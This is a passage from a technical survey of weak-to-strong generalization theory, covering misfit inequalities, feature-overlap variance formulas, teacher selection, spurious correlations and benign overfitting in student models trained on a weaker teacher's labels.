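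D(p, q) = ψ(p) − ψ(q) − ∇ψ(q)·(p − q)

Choosing ψ(p) = |p|² gives squared distance, and choosing ψ(p) = Σ pᵢ log pᵢ gives the KL divergence. Besides convexity and realizability, their theorem assumes *sequential consistency*, meaning that predictions whose divergence from a fixed point shrinks to zero must converge to that point. They describe this as a weak requirement. It lets them replace exact minimisation with a student close enough to the best fit, which satisfies the inequality up to an arbitrarily small error. The main version of the theorem assumes that the inputs take finitely many values, and an appendix covers the general case.

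Convexity is harder to satisfy here than in regression. Suppose two classifiers each have a linear head followed by a sigmoid, which turns a score into a probability. The average of their probabilities is generally not the output of any single such classifier. Mulgund and Pabbaraju address this by training a weighted average of the probabilities from k such classifiers, learning both the heads and the weights. In the two-point example above, weighted averages of the two members would recover the entire segment.

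For this student they still assume realizability, but they replace convexity with a condition that keeps the heads' probabilities from getting too close to 0 or 1, which a penalty on large weights can enforce. The inequality then holds up to an error of order 1/√k, or √(c/k) with c categories. When they raised k from 1 to 100, the difference between misfit and gain shrank on every dataset except ImageNet, where they suspect that the 1,000 categories dominate the error. However, reverse KL is non-convex for these heads, so training may not find the minimum. Averaging also enlarges the class, which can reduce the gain. In the two-point example with the teacher at (1, 1), filling in the gap between the points cut the gain from 2 to 1.

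Yao and colleagues keep the convexity assumption but relax the others, proving a theorem for n weak labels and a target function outside the class. The theorem has extra terms of order √ε and 1/√n, where ε is the KL error of the best function in the class. The 1/√n term shrinks faster than the fourth-root term in the squared-error theorem.

### Ordinary cross-entropy training

The reverse divergence is not required for gain, even though the misfit inequality relies on it. Suppose the class is convex and contains the truth, and the student minimises the ordinary forward divergence KL(T, S). Moving from S toward y can't reduce the divergence any further, which works out to

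E[Σ yᵢTᵢ/Sᵢ] ≤ 1

The gain in KL error is −E[Σ yᵢ log(Tᵢ/Sᵢ)]. Since the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, the gain is at least −log 1 = 0. The gain is strictly positive if the student differs from the teacher and every category has positive probability under the true distribution.

Minimising the forward misfit, KL(T, S), removes only the guarantee about the size of the gain, which can then be smaller than the misfit. Suppose a single input has two categories, the true probability of the first is 0.9, the teacher predicts 0.5, and the student can predict anything from 0.9 to 0.99. The student learns 0.9, which matches the true probability, so its gain is KL(y, T) = 0.37, while the misfit is KL(T, S) = 0.51.

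A softmax layer on frozen features (the version of the sigmoid head for several categories) doesn't have a convex set of probabilities, so this argument doesn't apply to it directly. But its raw scores, the *logits*, do form a convex set, as Mulgund and Pabbaraju note. If the truth is also a softmax of some weighted sum of the features, ordinary cross-entropy training with unlimited labels gives an exact relation:

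KL(S, y) = KL(T, y) − KL(T, S)

Here the gain equals the misfit, but the error is now KL(S, y), with the truth y as the second argument. This error is infinite whenever y gives zero probability to a category to which the model gives some probability. The relation is therefore no help on tasks where each question has one certainly correct answer.

The earlier paper *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats both directions for regression. It normalises each model's outputs over all inputs to form a probability distribution. With a convex class and realizability, the reverse direction gives the misfit inequality. For the forward direction, the paper adds an assumption about the models' confidence.

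The same paper also has a classification result that requires neither convexity nor realizability. For some positive constant K,

|KL(y, S) − KL(y, T)| ≤ K√KL(T, S)

This only limits how far the two models' errors can differ. The student could do better or worse than the teacher by the same amount, so its improvement in the other theorems depends on assumptions about its function class.

Experimental results conflict on which direction works better. In the reverse-KL study, reverse KL beat forward KL in all 12 comparisons with GPT-2-family students, on datasets of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, compared the corresponding cross-entropy losses on GPT-2 and Qwen models. The reverse loss did better for all six teacher–student pairs on the helpfulness data but for only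 one of six on the harmlessness data. They fine-tuned all the students' weights, so neither loss was tested with the convex class that the theorems assume.

### Averaging over teachers instead of assuming convexity

Xu and colleagues also prove a misfit inequality without convexity, realizability or sequential consistency. They treat the teacher and student as random, since both depend on randomly drawn data, and average the errors over that randomness. For a given student S, let T̄ be the average of all the teachers that could have produced it, weighted by how likely each one is. They call this the *posterior mean teacher*. For squared error,

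E d(S, y) ≤ E d(T, y) − E d(S, T) + 2√(E d(S, y)) × √(E d(S, T̄))

The proof uses the same identity as before, but averaging over the teachers that lead to the same student replaces T with T̄ in the cross term. The earlier theorems use convexity to show that this term is nonnegative, whereas Xu and colleagues bound its size with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

Their inequality therefore always holds, but it doesn't always imply a gain. With the teacher fixed at (1.6, 1) and the two-point class, T̄ is just the teacher, and the last term is 10.32. The inequality then bounds the student's error, which is 9, by 10.92, while the teacher's error is only 3.56.

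A gain can be guaranteed without convexity if the student is close to the posterior mean teacher. If the two are equal, the last term disappears and the average gain equals the average misfit. Suppose the truth is (0, 0), the student can only return (0, 5) or (2, 0), and the teacher is equally likely to be (2, 1) or (2, −1). The student picks (2, 0) in both cases, which is the average of the two teachers. The teacher's error is 5. The student keeps the 4 that both teachers share and removes the 1 that varies between them, so the gain is 1, equal to the misfit, even though the class is not convex and doesn't contain the truth.

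A developer with a single teacher can't compute the posterior mean. As a stand-in, Xu and colleagues trained several teachers on separate data and averaged their predictions. Students trained on the averages had lower test loss than students of single teachers. This supports the idea that averaging out teacher noise helps, but averaging several teachers also adds information that a single teacher's labels don't contain.

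They also work through a regression example in which the condition provably holds. The teacher has d random coefficients, each with variance B around its mean. The student is a much wider network with a random, frozen first layer, and it trains its top layer on n weak labels with a small penalty, where n is less than d. As all the sizes grow, the last term of the inequality vanishes and the misfit tends to B(1 − n/d), so the gain tends to the same value. If n/d is 3/4, for instance, the gain tends to B/4.

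The example is less general than the theorem. Its student trains a linear layer on fixed features, so its class is convex, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. The setup also bounds the total size of the teacher's average coefficients while the random variation grows with d. In the limit, the teacher's predictions are almost entirely noise, and a student with too few labels to fit all of it improves on the teacher by leaving some out. As n approaches d, the student can fit nearly all of the noise and the improvement goes to zero.

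## Students whose features differ from the teacher's

The misfit inequality relates a student's gain to the part of the teacher's function that the student can't represent, but it doesn't explain why a teacher would have such a part. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason. A teacher that learns from noisy labels fits some of the noise, which spreads over all the features the teacher uses. A student that lacks some of those features can't learn the noise in them.

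### The variance formula

The teacher and student are both linear heads on frozen features. The teacher learns from n examples, each labelled with the true value plus noise of variance σ². It then labels m new inputs, and the student fits those labels by least squares with no penalty.

A model's *intrinsic dimension* is the number of independent directions its features span. If a network outputs 2,000 features but all of them are weighted sums of the same 40, its intrinsic dimension is 40. The teacher's intrinsic dimension is d_T and the student's is d_S. The *correlation dimension* c measures how much the two sets of directions overlap. It is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between them, so it is zero if they are perpendicular and equals the smaller dimension if one set contains the other.

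The *variance* is the part of a model's expected squared error that comes from label noise. For Gaussian features, Dong and colleagues calculate it exactly:

teacher's variance = σ² d_T / (n − d_T − 1)

student's variance = σ² [c + (d_S/m)(d_T − c)] / (n − d_T − 1)

The student reproduces in full the teacher's noise in the c directions they share, however many weak labels it is trained on. The teacher's noise in other directions is unrelated to the student's features, so it acts like random label error, and least squares reduces it to a fraction d_S/m of its original size. Dong and colleagues give the example of a teacher that recognises a car's brand from its bodywork and a student that recognises it from the logo. The teacher's mistakes about bodywork have almost nothing to do with logos, so they cancel out over many cars.

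Subtracting the two formulas gives the reduction in variance:

σ² (d_T − c)(1 − d_S/m) / (n − d_T − 1)

The student may also have its own approximation error. Dong and colleagues show that this can reduce the gain by at most the size of that error.

As an invented example, let σ² = 1, d_T = 40 and n = 141, so that the teacher's variance is 0.4.

| Student's features | d_S | c | Student's variance, m = 1,000 | Unlimited weak labels |
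|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the teacher's | 40 | 40 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| The teacher's plus 20 more | 60 | 40 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Half of the teacher's | 20 | 20 | 0.204 | 0.200 |
| Half shared, half new | 40 | 20 | 0.208 | 0.200 |
| One shared, 39 new | 40 | 1 | 0.026 | 0.010 |

The reduction in variance depends on which of the teacher's feature directions the student lacks. The student with only half of the teacher's features cuts the variance almost in half, while the student with the richest features doesn't improve on the teacher. Directions that only the student has don't reduce the variance, and with finitely many weak labels they add a little.

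The overlap can't shrink to zero in a useful example. If both models can represent the true function, both must contain its direction, which is why the last row keeps one shared feature. Dong and colleagues also discuss c = 0, but in their model the two approximation errors then sum to at least the variance of the true function, so both can be small only if the function is close to constant.

In the simulations by Dong and colleagues, the true function spreads a unit vector over 20,000 dimensions, only 300 of which carry any signal, so its variance averages about 0.0003. With label noise of 0.01, the student beat the teacher at both a low overlap (10) and a high one (90). But a model that always predicted zero would have had an error of only about 0.0003, so the simulations confirm the formula for noise without showing much about learning a substantial function. When they lowered the noise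 to 0.0004, about the size of the approximation errors, the student sometimes failed to beat the teacher.

The formula also measures the student's error on the same m inputs it trained on, though against the truth. On fresh Gaussian inputs, the factor d_S/m becomes d_S/(m − d_S − 1), so the student needs more than about 2d_S weak labels, instead of d_S, to reduce the variance. The difference is negligible in the table but matters when weak labels are scarce.

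Dong and colleagues also tested the idea on UTKFace, a set of 23,708 face photographs labelled with age. The student was CLIP, an image model trained on captioned pictures, and the teachers were five sizes of ResNet, an older family of image classifiers. The student closed a larger share of the gap between teacher and ceiling when noise was added to the training labels, as the theory predicts.

Dong and colleagues' evidence on overlap is weaker. The two models' features live in spaces of different sizes, so they matched them with a random matrix before measuring the angles. On average, this gives an overlap of d_S × d_T divided by the larger feature count, whatever the two models represent. They report that students did better when the overlap was a smaller share of d_T, but this pattern therefore can't show that real misalignment between features was the cause.

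### Whether the student must lack something

Suppose the student's features include every direction the teacher uses, there are at least d_S weak labels, and training has no penalty. The student then copies the teacher, and the gain is exactly zero. With that many labels and no penalty, a gain therefore requires the teacher to use at least one direction that the student lacks.

The student's features need not differ from the teacher's when there are fewer weak labels than features. Zeinalpour and Najafi study regression where teacher and student share all p features, and a student with m < p weak labels keeps only the part of the teacher's coefficients that lies in a random m-dimensional subspace. They prove that, on average, the student keeps at least as large a fraction of the inputs' high-variance directions as of their low-variance ones. These average fractions add up to m across the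 p directions. Every direction loses something, so the student discards signal as well as noise, and it improves on the teacher only if removing noise helps more than losing signal hurts.

They work out this balance when the variance of the i-th direction is i^(−α), the true coefficients are equally large on average in every direction, and the teacher also has fewer examples than features. When m and p grow in proportion, the student gains for every m below p if α is above 1 and at most 2, but only when m/p exceeds a critical ratio if α is between 2 and about 2.4.

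Simulations with 400 features and 200 labelled examples agreed fairly well with the theory. With α = 2.2 and a noise variance of 0.5, the theory predicted a break-even point of 34 weak labels, and the simulated students broke even at 38. With a noise variance of 2, the student gained with one or two weak labels, lost with 3 to 29, and gained again with 30 or more. A shortage of labels can therefore replace a difference in features, but the number of labels that works depends on the noise and on how the inputs vary.

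Zeinalpour and Najafi also study teachers and students with different features. Each model's features are its own random mixtures of the p inputs, and only some of the inputs carry signal. The teacher trains on unlimited noiseless data, so its error comes entirely from having too few features. In the limit of large dimensions, their formulas imply that the student can outperform the teacher only if it has more features. The number of weak labels and the number of student features must also both exceed the number of signal-carrying inputs. But if both exceed p, the student copies the teacher.

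The number of weak labels or the number of student features, whichever is smaller, does the filtering, and Zeinalpour and Najafi call it the *active bottleneck*. One of their simulated settings has 400 inputs, 20 of which carry signal, a teacher with 16 features and a student with 320. Their formulas predict that the student beats the teacher with 45 to 143 weak labels, when the labels are the bottleneck, then does worse until it has about 649, and beats the teacher again from there on. In the middle range, the number of labels passes the number of student features, where least squares becomes unstable. Beyond 649 labels, the student's features are the bottleneck and more labels only help.

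A capacity advantage is therefore necessary in the random-feature setting but replaceable in the shared-feature setting. These results don't conflict because the settings differ in both their features and the source of the teacher's error.

### Which errors the student inherits

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact account that doesn't depend on why the teacher is wrong. Split the teacher's error function, T − y, into the part that the student's features can represent and the remainder. For a linear head with unlimited weak labels and no penalty,

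student's error = A + inherited error

gain = filtered error − A

where the *inherited error* is the average square of the representable part, the *filtered error* is the average square of the remainder, and A is the student's approximation error. The student therefore gains exactly when it filters out more error than its own features cause. If the teacher uses only features the student has, the remainder is just what the student itself can't represent, so the filtered error equals A and the gain is zero, as in the case of identical features.

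A more accurate teacher can therefore produce a worse student. Suppose A = 0, and compare two teachers:

| Teacher | Inherited error | Filtered error | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| More accurate | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The less accurate teacher makes large mistakes that the student can't copy, while the more accurate one makes small mistakes that the student copies in full. Li and Cai give an example of two worlds in which the teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. They also prove that if the teacher's error W is larger than A, the student's error can be anything from A to A + W. W and A therefore don't determine whether the student is more accurate than the teacher.

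The same problem arises when a developer combines several teachers. The usual method gives more weight to accurate teachers and to teachers whose errors cancel, but it counts errors that the student would have filtered out. Li and Cai construct cases in which the student's error above A is arbitrarily many times larger with these weights than with the best ones. In a simulated collection of teachers, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed equally in all directions and 0.34 when they had more structure. Li and Cai leave open how often this problem occurs with real teachers.

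Unlabelled data isn't enough to determine which teacher to use, for the same reason that weak labels aren't enough to identify their own mistakes. In one of Li and Cai's examples, a teacher makes the same predictions in two worlds, but its error is 3.25 in the first and 11.25 in the second. The student's error is 1 higher than the teacher's in the first world and 3 lower in the second.

A few true labels help a lot. If the developer trains one student per teacher and uses n true labels to choose how to mix the students, the expected extra error compared with the best mixture is at most (k − 1)v/n, where k is the number of teachers and v bounds the average squared label at any input. This bound depends on the number of teachers and not on the number of features the student has, so choosing a mixture for eight teachers needs far fewer labels than training a large head from scratch.

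With a single teacher and A = 0, the inherited error is the teacher's error minus the misfit. Charikar and colleagues used this difference to choose among teachers. They chose wrongly once, but that doesn't contradict the theory, because their weak labels were limited and A was probably not zero.

### When the groups in the data change

Whether a student can represent an error depends on the inputs as well as the features. Two features that are unrelated in one dataset may be related in another, so a student that filters out an error on the first dataset may reproduce it on the second. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) study a version of this problem in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*

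A standard example is a classifier for cows and camels. Most cows in the training photos stand in pastures and most camels in deserts, but a minority of photos reverse the pairing. Liu and colleagues give both the teacher and the student the *core* features that determine the answer, which here describe the animal. Each model also has *group* features, mixed with the core ones, that describe whether the background is typical. The teacher has at least as many group features as the student, and any extra ones give it more places to store noise.

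Let ℓ be the minority's share of the teacher's labelled data, u its share of the student's unlabelled data and t its share of the test data. If the two models' group features are unrelated and weak labels are plentiful, Liu and colleagues' formulas give

gain = (σ²d/n) × [g + M((t − ℓ)² − (u − ℓ)²)]

where d is the number of core features, g is the number of group features the teacher uses, and M is the squared distance between the groups relative to the spread within one. The term g is the gain from differing features. The term with u is a penalty for giving the student a different mix of groups from the teacher's.

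The penalty arises because the student lacks the teacher's group features and so averages over them. The teacher's noise in those features averages out best at the mix of groups the teacher trained on. At any other mix, some of the noise becomes error on the core features. The student can represent those features, so it inherits the error.

For example, let g = 2, M = 50, ℓ = 0.4 and t = 0.5. If the unlabelled data also have a 40% minority, the bracket is 2.5 and the student gains. With a 10% minority, it is −2 and the student does worse than the teacher, however many weak labels it gets. Liu and colleagues use the same three proportions and find that the gain disappears once M exceeds 12.5g.

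The direction of this effect is more certain than the break-even point. The penalty grows without limit as the groups move apart, but a teacher whose training data are 40% minority could fit two well-separated groups almost independently. Its error on each group would then depend mainly on the number of training examples from that group, and hardly at all on the distance between the groups.

Experiments on four image datasets support the predicted direction. Liu and colleagues trained classification heads on frozen features from five pretrained vision models, pairing weaker models with stronger ones. When the teacher's data and the student's unlabelled data both had the original imbalance, the average gain was positive on all four datasets, and it fell as the unlabelled data became more balanced. When the teacher's data were balanced, the gain rose as the unlabelled data became more balanced.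 Correcting the imbalance only in the student's data may therefore reduce the gain.

### How much rests on linear heads and Gaussian features

Li and Cai's formula holds for any distribution of inputs and any pattern of teacher errors. It assumes squared error and a student whose predictions are linear in its labels, so that doubling every label doubles every prediction. Linear heads meet the linearity condition, with or without a fixed ridge penalty, though the penalty is another kind of filter and adds a term to the formula. Full fine-tuning breaks the condition, as does choosing the penalty separately for each set of labels.

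Dong and colleagues' exact variance formula assumes Gaussian features. For other features, they prove an upper bound of the same form, multiplied by an unspecified constant. For example, if the student shares half of the teacher's directions and the constant is 3, the bound does not rule out a student worse than its teacher. They also prove only upper bounds for the version with ridge penalties.

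The proof also treats uncorrelated features as independent, which is correct for Gaussian features but not in general. For example, if x is symmetric around zero, x and x² are uncorrelated even though x determines x². This doesn't matter with unlimited weak labels, because least squares then ignores anything uncorrelated with the student's features, but the factor d_S/m may be wrong when labels are limited.

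Zeinalpour and Najafi's thresholds are approximations for Gaussian inputs in high dimensions. They conjecture that the same pattern holds for other inputs whose variance declines gradually from one direction to the next, but not for all inputs with unequal variances.

All of these analyses also fix the features in advance. Dong and colleagues justify this with earlier research suggesting that fine-tuning changes a large pretrained network so little that it behaves like a linear model, with one feature for each trainable weight. If fine-tuning does change the features, a student could develop the directions it lacked and then learn the teacher's noise in them, so its gain would depend on how long it trained.

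## Benign overfitting: gain from a student that fits every weak label

Some of Zeinalpour and Najafi's regression students outperform their teachers despite fitting every weak label, including the wrong ones. Such overfitting is *benign*, as opposed to *harmful* overfitting, where fitting the noise ruins predictions on new inputs.

### Where the wrong labels go

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) gives a small example. The true answer y is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The student has a feature equal to y, while the teacher has only a noisy version, √η·y + √(1 − η)·ζ, where ζ is independent noise and η, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the signal. Each model also has d − 1 features of pure noise with tiny variance, and fits a linear function with almost no regularization.

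The teacher's best prediction is T = ηy + √(η(1 − η))·ζ, which is 0.6y + 0.49ζ when η = 0.6. Its squared error is then 0.4, with 0.16 from the missing 0.4y and 0.24 from the noise ζ. The student trains on these labels, but because ζ is unrelated to y, it predicts about 0.6y on new inputs, and its error is only about 0.16. In general, the teacher's error is 1 − η and the student's is (1 − η)².

On its training inputs, though, the student matches the teacher almost perfectly, including the 0.49ζ. It does this with the noise features, which are a separate list of d − 1 random numbers for each input. When d is large, the lists of any two training inputs are nearly perpendicular, so the student can add a small multiple of one input's list to its weights to correct its output on that input while hardly changing its output on any other. On a new input, the n corrections together add an average squared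 error of about 0.24n/(d − n), which is 0.000024 with 1,000 training examples and 10 million features. According to *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026), such a model can change noticeably when one training example changes, but mostly in directions that contribute little to average prediction error.

The student could also store the 0.6y in its noise features, and would then learn nothing. It doesn't because training selects the smallest weights that fit the labels. One weight on the signal feature accounts for the common part of all n labels, while the noise features would need a separate correction for each example. The signal feature gets nearly all of the 0.6y only if the total variance of the noise features, σ², is much smaller than n. If σ² equalled n and the teacher stayed the same, the student would put a weight of only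 0.3 on y, and its error would be 0.49, worse than the teacher's 0.4.

In this example, the misfit is close to zero on the training inputs but 0.24 on new inputs. The misfit on new inputs exactly equals the gain, as the misfit inequality predicts for a linear head that can represent the truth. A developer who measured the misfit only on the training data would wrongly conclude that the student had copied its teacher.

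The student doesn't need to fit the noise to gain. If we delete its noise features, it can no longer fit the labels, but it still learns 0.6y and has an error of 0.16. The noise features only let it fit the wrong labels without much harm, and only if there are enough of them. Xue and colleagues assume that d is much larger than n², but the formula above suggests that in this example d only needs to exceed roughly 2n. At d = 2n, the stored noise adds 0.24 to the error, which exactly cancels the gain, and with d between n and 2n the overfitting is harmful. Low-dimensional data are a separate case. According to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), almost all the work on benign overfitting in neural networks concerns data with many more dimensions than examples.

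Xue and colleagues also prove a general version. It assumes that the student's minor directions are uniform enough to fit any labels, that a student trained on true labels would be almost perfect, and that the part of the teacher's error in the student's main directions is smaller than the teacher's total error by a fixed amount Δ. The student then fits its weak labels almost exactly, and its error is at most the teacher's minus Δ, up to a vanishing term. The assumption about Δ is close to the conclusion itself. It is a version of Li and Cai's condition that the student filters out more error than its own features cause.

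### A teacher that is barely better than a coin flip

In classification, the improvement can be much larger. If η = 0.01 in the example, the teacher gets the sign of y right about 53% of the time. The student predicts about 0.01y, which is a poor estimate of y but has the right sign on almost every input, as long as the stored noise is much smaller than 0.01. The squared errors are 0.99 for the teacher and 0.98 for the student. In random feature networks, a near-useless teacher can't help this much under squared error, since Oliveira and Paquette find that a student whose error scales as the square of its teacher's already attains Medvedev and colleagues' lower bound.

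Wu and Sahai prove a result of this kind in *Provable weak-to-strong generalization via benign overfitting*. The task is binary classification. The teacher trains on n true labels and then labels m = n^u new inputs, where u > 1. Both models are linear, and each uses the smallest weights that fit all its training labels. The student's features include every direction the teacher uses, so the student could represent the teacher exactly, and a gain can't come from features the student lacks.

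The inputs follow a *spiked covariance model*, in which a few directions have high variance and a great many have low variance. Three exponents describe each model's features:

- p sets the number of features, d = n^p. It is above 1, so there are more features than true labels.
- r sets the number of high-variance directions, s = n^r. It is below 1.
- q sets the share of the total variance that lies in the high-variance directions, n^(−q). A larger q means that they stand out less.

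Each low-variance direction has a variance of about 1, and each high-variance direction has a variance of v = n^(p − q − r). The true class is the sign of the input along one high-variance direction, which both the teacher and the student have. The teacher's directions are a subset of the student's, and that direction stands out less among them.

| | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| p, q, r | 2.4, 1.6, 0.2 | 1.6, 1.2, 0.2 |
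| Features, d | 1 trillion | 100 million |
| High-variance directions, s | 10 | 10 |
| Variance of each, v | 1,000 | 10 |

Even the student's signal is hard to find, because its ten high-variance directions together hold only a hundred-millionth of the total variance. Under the theorem's assumptions, principal component analysis, which looks for high-variance directions without using labels, can't recover them from the m inputs, so the student needs the weak labels to find them.

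### Signal against noise

Write R for the ratio of signal to noise in a model's output on a new input. Wu and Sahai call the two parts *survival* and *contamination*. The model's accuracy is

½ + arctan(R)/π

so R = 0 gives 50%, R = 1 gives 75%, and accuracy approaches 100% as R grows.

A rough calculation gives R. With so many low-variance features, any two inputs are nearly perpendicular, and each has a squared length of about d. The smallest weights that fit N labels are then close to the sum of all the inputs, each multiplied by its label (+1 or −1), divided by d. Every correct label pushes the weight on the signal direction the same way, so the signal grows in proportion to vN/d. In the low-variance directions the pushes have random signs, and the noise grows only as √(N/d). Ignoring constant factors,

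R = v√(N/d) for N true labels

R = c·v√(m/d) for m weak labels

where c is the teacher's own ratio, if that is small. The weak labels carry a fraction c of the signal of true labels, and the student makes up for it with numbers. (Noise in the other high-variance directions adds a further condition, that mc² is much larger than s. The example meets it easily.)

In the example, the teacher has c = 10 × √(100,000/100 million) ≈ 0.32, which gives an accuracy of about 60%. The student's results with two amounts of weakly labelled data are as follows.

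| Weak labels | u | R | Student's accuracy | As n grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 316,000 | 1.1 | 0.18 | 56% | tends to 50% |
| 316 million | 1.7 | 5.6 | 94% | tends to 100% |

The last column gives the two phases that Wu and Sahai prove, random guessing and near-perfect accuracy. The teacher's accuracy tends to 50% in both. The student fits every weak label in both rows, so fitting the labels exactly doesn't determine whether it succeeds. The same student trained on the teacher's own 100,000 true labels would also have R = 0.32 and tend to random guessing, so it does better with a large number of inaccurate labels than with a small number of true ones.

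### The threshold on the number of weak labels

Under Wu and Sahai's theorem, the student succeeds if

u > q_T + r_T − min(1 − r, p + 1 − 2(q + r))

and guesses at random if u is below this value. The subscript T marks the teacher's exponents. In the example the right-hand side is 1.4 − min(0.8, −0.2) = 1.6, which corresponds to 100 million weak labels. The table's two rows lie on either side of it.

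This threshold appears to be too high. The proof treats the teacher's weight vector, scaled to length 1, as the direction that determines the weak labels. But a label depends on each weight multiplied by the size of its feature, and the signal feature is larger than the low-variance ones, so the proof understates how much signal the labels carry. The rough calculation above includes the feature sizes, and there c·v√(m/d) grows with n once u exceeds 1.4, or 10 million labels. The theorem's guarantee of success still holds, because more signal only helps, but its prediction of failure seems wrong between the two thresholds. The row with 316,000 labels is below both.

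The theorem is also about near-perfect accuracy, which is a much stronger demand than gain. The student outperforms the teacher as soon as its R exceeds c, which happens when

v²m > d

up to a constant factor. In the example this takes only a million weak labels. Between 1 million and 10 million, the student is better than the teacher even though, for the matching exponents, both tend to random guessing as n grows. "Random guessing" in the theorem therefore doesn't mean no gain.

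The correction also changes Wu and Sahai's conclusion, drawn from their threshold, that a student can't improve on a teacher with exactly the same features. In the rough calculation, the teacher matters only through c. A teacher with the student's features and 100,000 true labels has c = 0.32, the same as the weak teacher in the example, so the student would learn just as well from its labels. This agrees with Zeinalpour and Najafi's result for shared features.

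More weak labels don't help indefinitely. The theorem requires u to be below both q + r and (p + 1 + q + r − q_T − r_T)/2, which are 1.8 and 1.9 in the example. Wu and Sahai assume the second bound for technical reasons but believe it is essentially tight. They also expect a student trained by gradient descent to imitate the teacher once it has many more weak labels than features, as in the copying argument.

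The simulations agreed with the predicted successes and failures, but they used n = 50 and at most about 160 weak labels. At that size an exponent of 1.4 is hard to tell from one of 1.6, so the simulations can't be used to determine where the threshold lies.

### A student that learns its own features

The students so far are linear, but Oh and colleagues study a small neural network. Each input has three patches in random order, two containing signals of the class and one containing noise. Signals can be easy or hard to learn, as a dog's face is easier to learn from photographs than its tail. A fraction p_e of the inputs contain only easy signals, a fraction p_h contain only hard signals, and a fraction p_b contain one of each.

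The teacher is a linear convolutional network, which applies the same weights to every patch and sums the results. A hard signal indicates the same class whether its sign is plus or minus, so no such network does better than a coin flip on hard-only inputs. After training, the teacher labels nearly everything else correctly, so its error is close to p_h/2. The student is a two-layer network with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. It can use different units for the two signs, and some setting of its weights makes no errors.

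The student learns hard signals from inputs that contain both an easy and a hard signal. The teacher labels these inputs correctly because it recognises the easy signal, so the student can connect the hard signal with the correct class. The teacher mislabels inputs with only a hard signal half the time, but the correctly labelled mixed inputs outweigh them.

What happens when the student goes on to fit every label depends on the amount of data. In what Oh and colleagues call the *data-scarce* regime, the student fits the labels mostly by memorising each input's noise patch. The outcome depends on

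B = n p_b² h⁴ / (σ⁴d)

where n is the number of weakly labelled inputs, h is the length of the hard-signal vector, σ is the noise level and d is the number of dimensions in a patch. If B is above some constant, the student fits every wrong label and its test error is still close to zero. If B is below a smaller constant, the overfitting is harmful and the error is at least 0.12p_h. The boundary is tight in the sense that the two thresholds differ only by a constant factor. But the teacher's error is about 0.5p_h, so this lower bound would still allow the student to make a quarter as many errors as the teacher. It proves that the student stays well short of perfect, not that it fails to gain.

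In simulations with d = 2,000 and a teacher that was 85.1% accurate, a student trained on 75 examples (B ≈ 0.5) reached perfect training accuracy but did about as well as the teacher on new inputs. With 2,000 examples (B ≈ 13.5), the student was more accurate than the teacher.

In the *data-abundant* regime, by contrast, the student learns the signals faster than it memorises noise. Oh and colleagues prove that early in training it predicts the true label of every training input, even where the weak label is wrong, and that its test error is near zero. They don't prove what happens afterwards. In a simulation with 20,000 examples, the student's test accuracy was almost perfect early on, then fell while its accuracy on the weak labels kept rising. In such runs the student often ended up no better than the teacher, or worse. Their explanation is that once the student has fitted the correct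 labels, the wrong labels on hard-only inputs produce most of the remaining loss, and reducing it makes the student forget the hard signals.

The theorem also doesn't cover this run, because it assumes more dimensions than examples. In 2,000 dimensions, 20,000 noise patches can't be nearly perpendicular, so the student has less room to memorize each wrong label separately. This may explain part of the decline.

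Oh and colleagues looked for the same pattern in altered images of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell odd from even. They made the digits 4 to 9 hard by dimming them to 2% of their brightness. They also replaced the borders with noise and joined two digits that were both odd or both even.

| Weakly labelled images | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% |
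| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% |

The gain rises and then shrinks, as the theory predicts. But the evidence is weak, because the results are averages of five runs and the student's accuracy had standard deviations of 1.2 to 4 points.

### Which conditions these models need

Interpolation is not required for gain. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves large gains for students trained with a penalty on large weights. In some cases the student's error shrinks with more data at the best possible rate even though the teacher's error doesn't shrink at all. Interpolation can also hurt performance. Wu and Sahai compared their interpolating student with one that averages the examples of a class, which approximates the first few steps of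 gradient descent. At n = 50 the averaging student did significantly better.

Underfitting isn't necessary either. In the theory of Lang and colleagues, a student corrects a wrong weak label by following similar inputs whose labels are right. Xue and colleagues point out that this attributes error correction entirely to underfitting, meaning that the student doesn't fit the teacher's wrong labels. The interpolating students fit every weak label, including the wrong ones, and improve on the teacher by disagreeing with it only on new inputs.

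The unequal variances are harder to do without. If the signal direction in Wu and Sahai's model had the same variance as all the others, v would be 1 and the student's ratio would be c√(m/d). That is below the teacher's c whenever there are fewer weak labels than features, so the interpolating student would do worse than its teacher until it had enough labels to copy it. Up to constant factors, gain in this model requires v²m > d, within the theorem's range of m. This condition is not necessary in general, because ridge penalties or a smaller set of features can produce gain without it.

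The true class must also depend on the high-variance directions. Wu and Sahai argue, with a heuristic calculation, that near-perfect accuracy requires it to depend on only one of them. That looks stricter than necessary, because all the high-variance directions in their model have the same variance, so a rotation can turn any combination of them into a single axis. Dependence on low-variance directions does prevent near-perfect accuracy. For example, if the class depends equally on one high-variance and one low-variance direction, the student learns only the first, and its accuracy levels off at 75%. That is still a gain over a teacher that is 60% accurate. Wu and Sahai expect real data to behave this way, with transitions between intermediate levels of error.

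The teacher's mistakes must mostly avoid the student's high-variance directions. In Xue and colleagues' example, the student reproduces the missing 0.4y in full because it lies along the student's signal feature. Wu and Sahai expect something similar if they add a group of directions with intermediate variance in the student's features. If the teacher put most of its weight on such a direction, the student would eventually learn to imitate the teacher, given enough weak labels.

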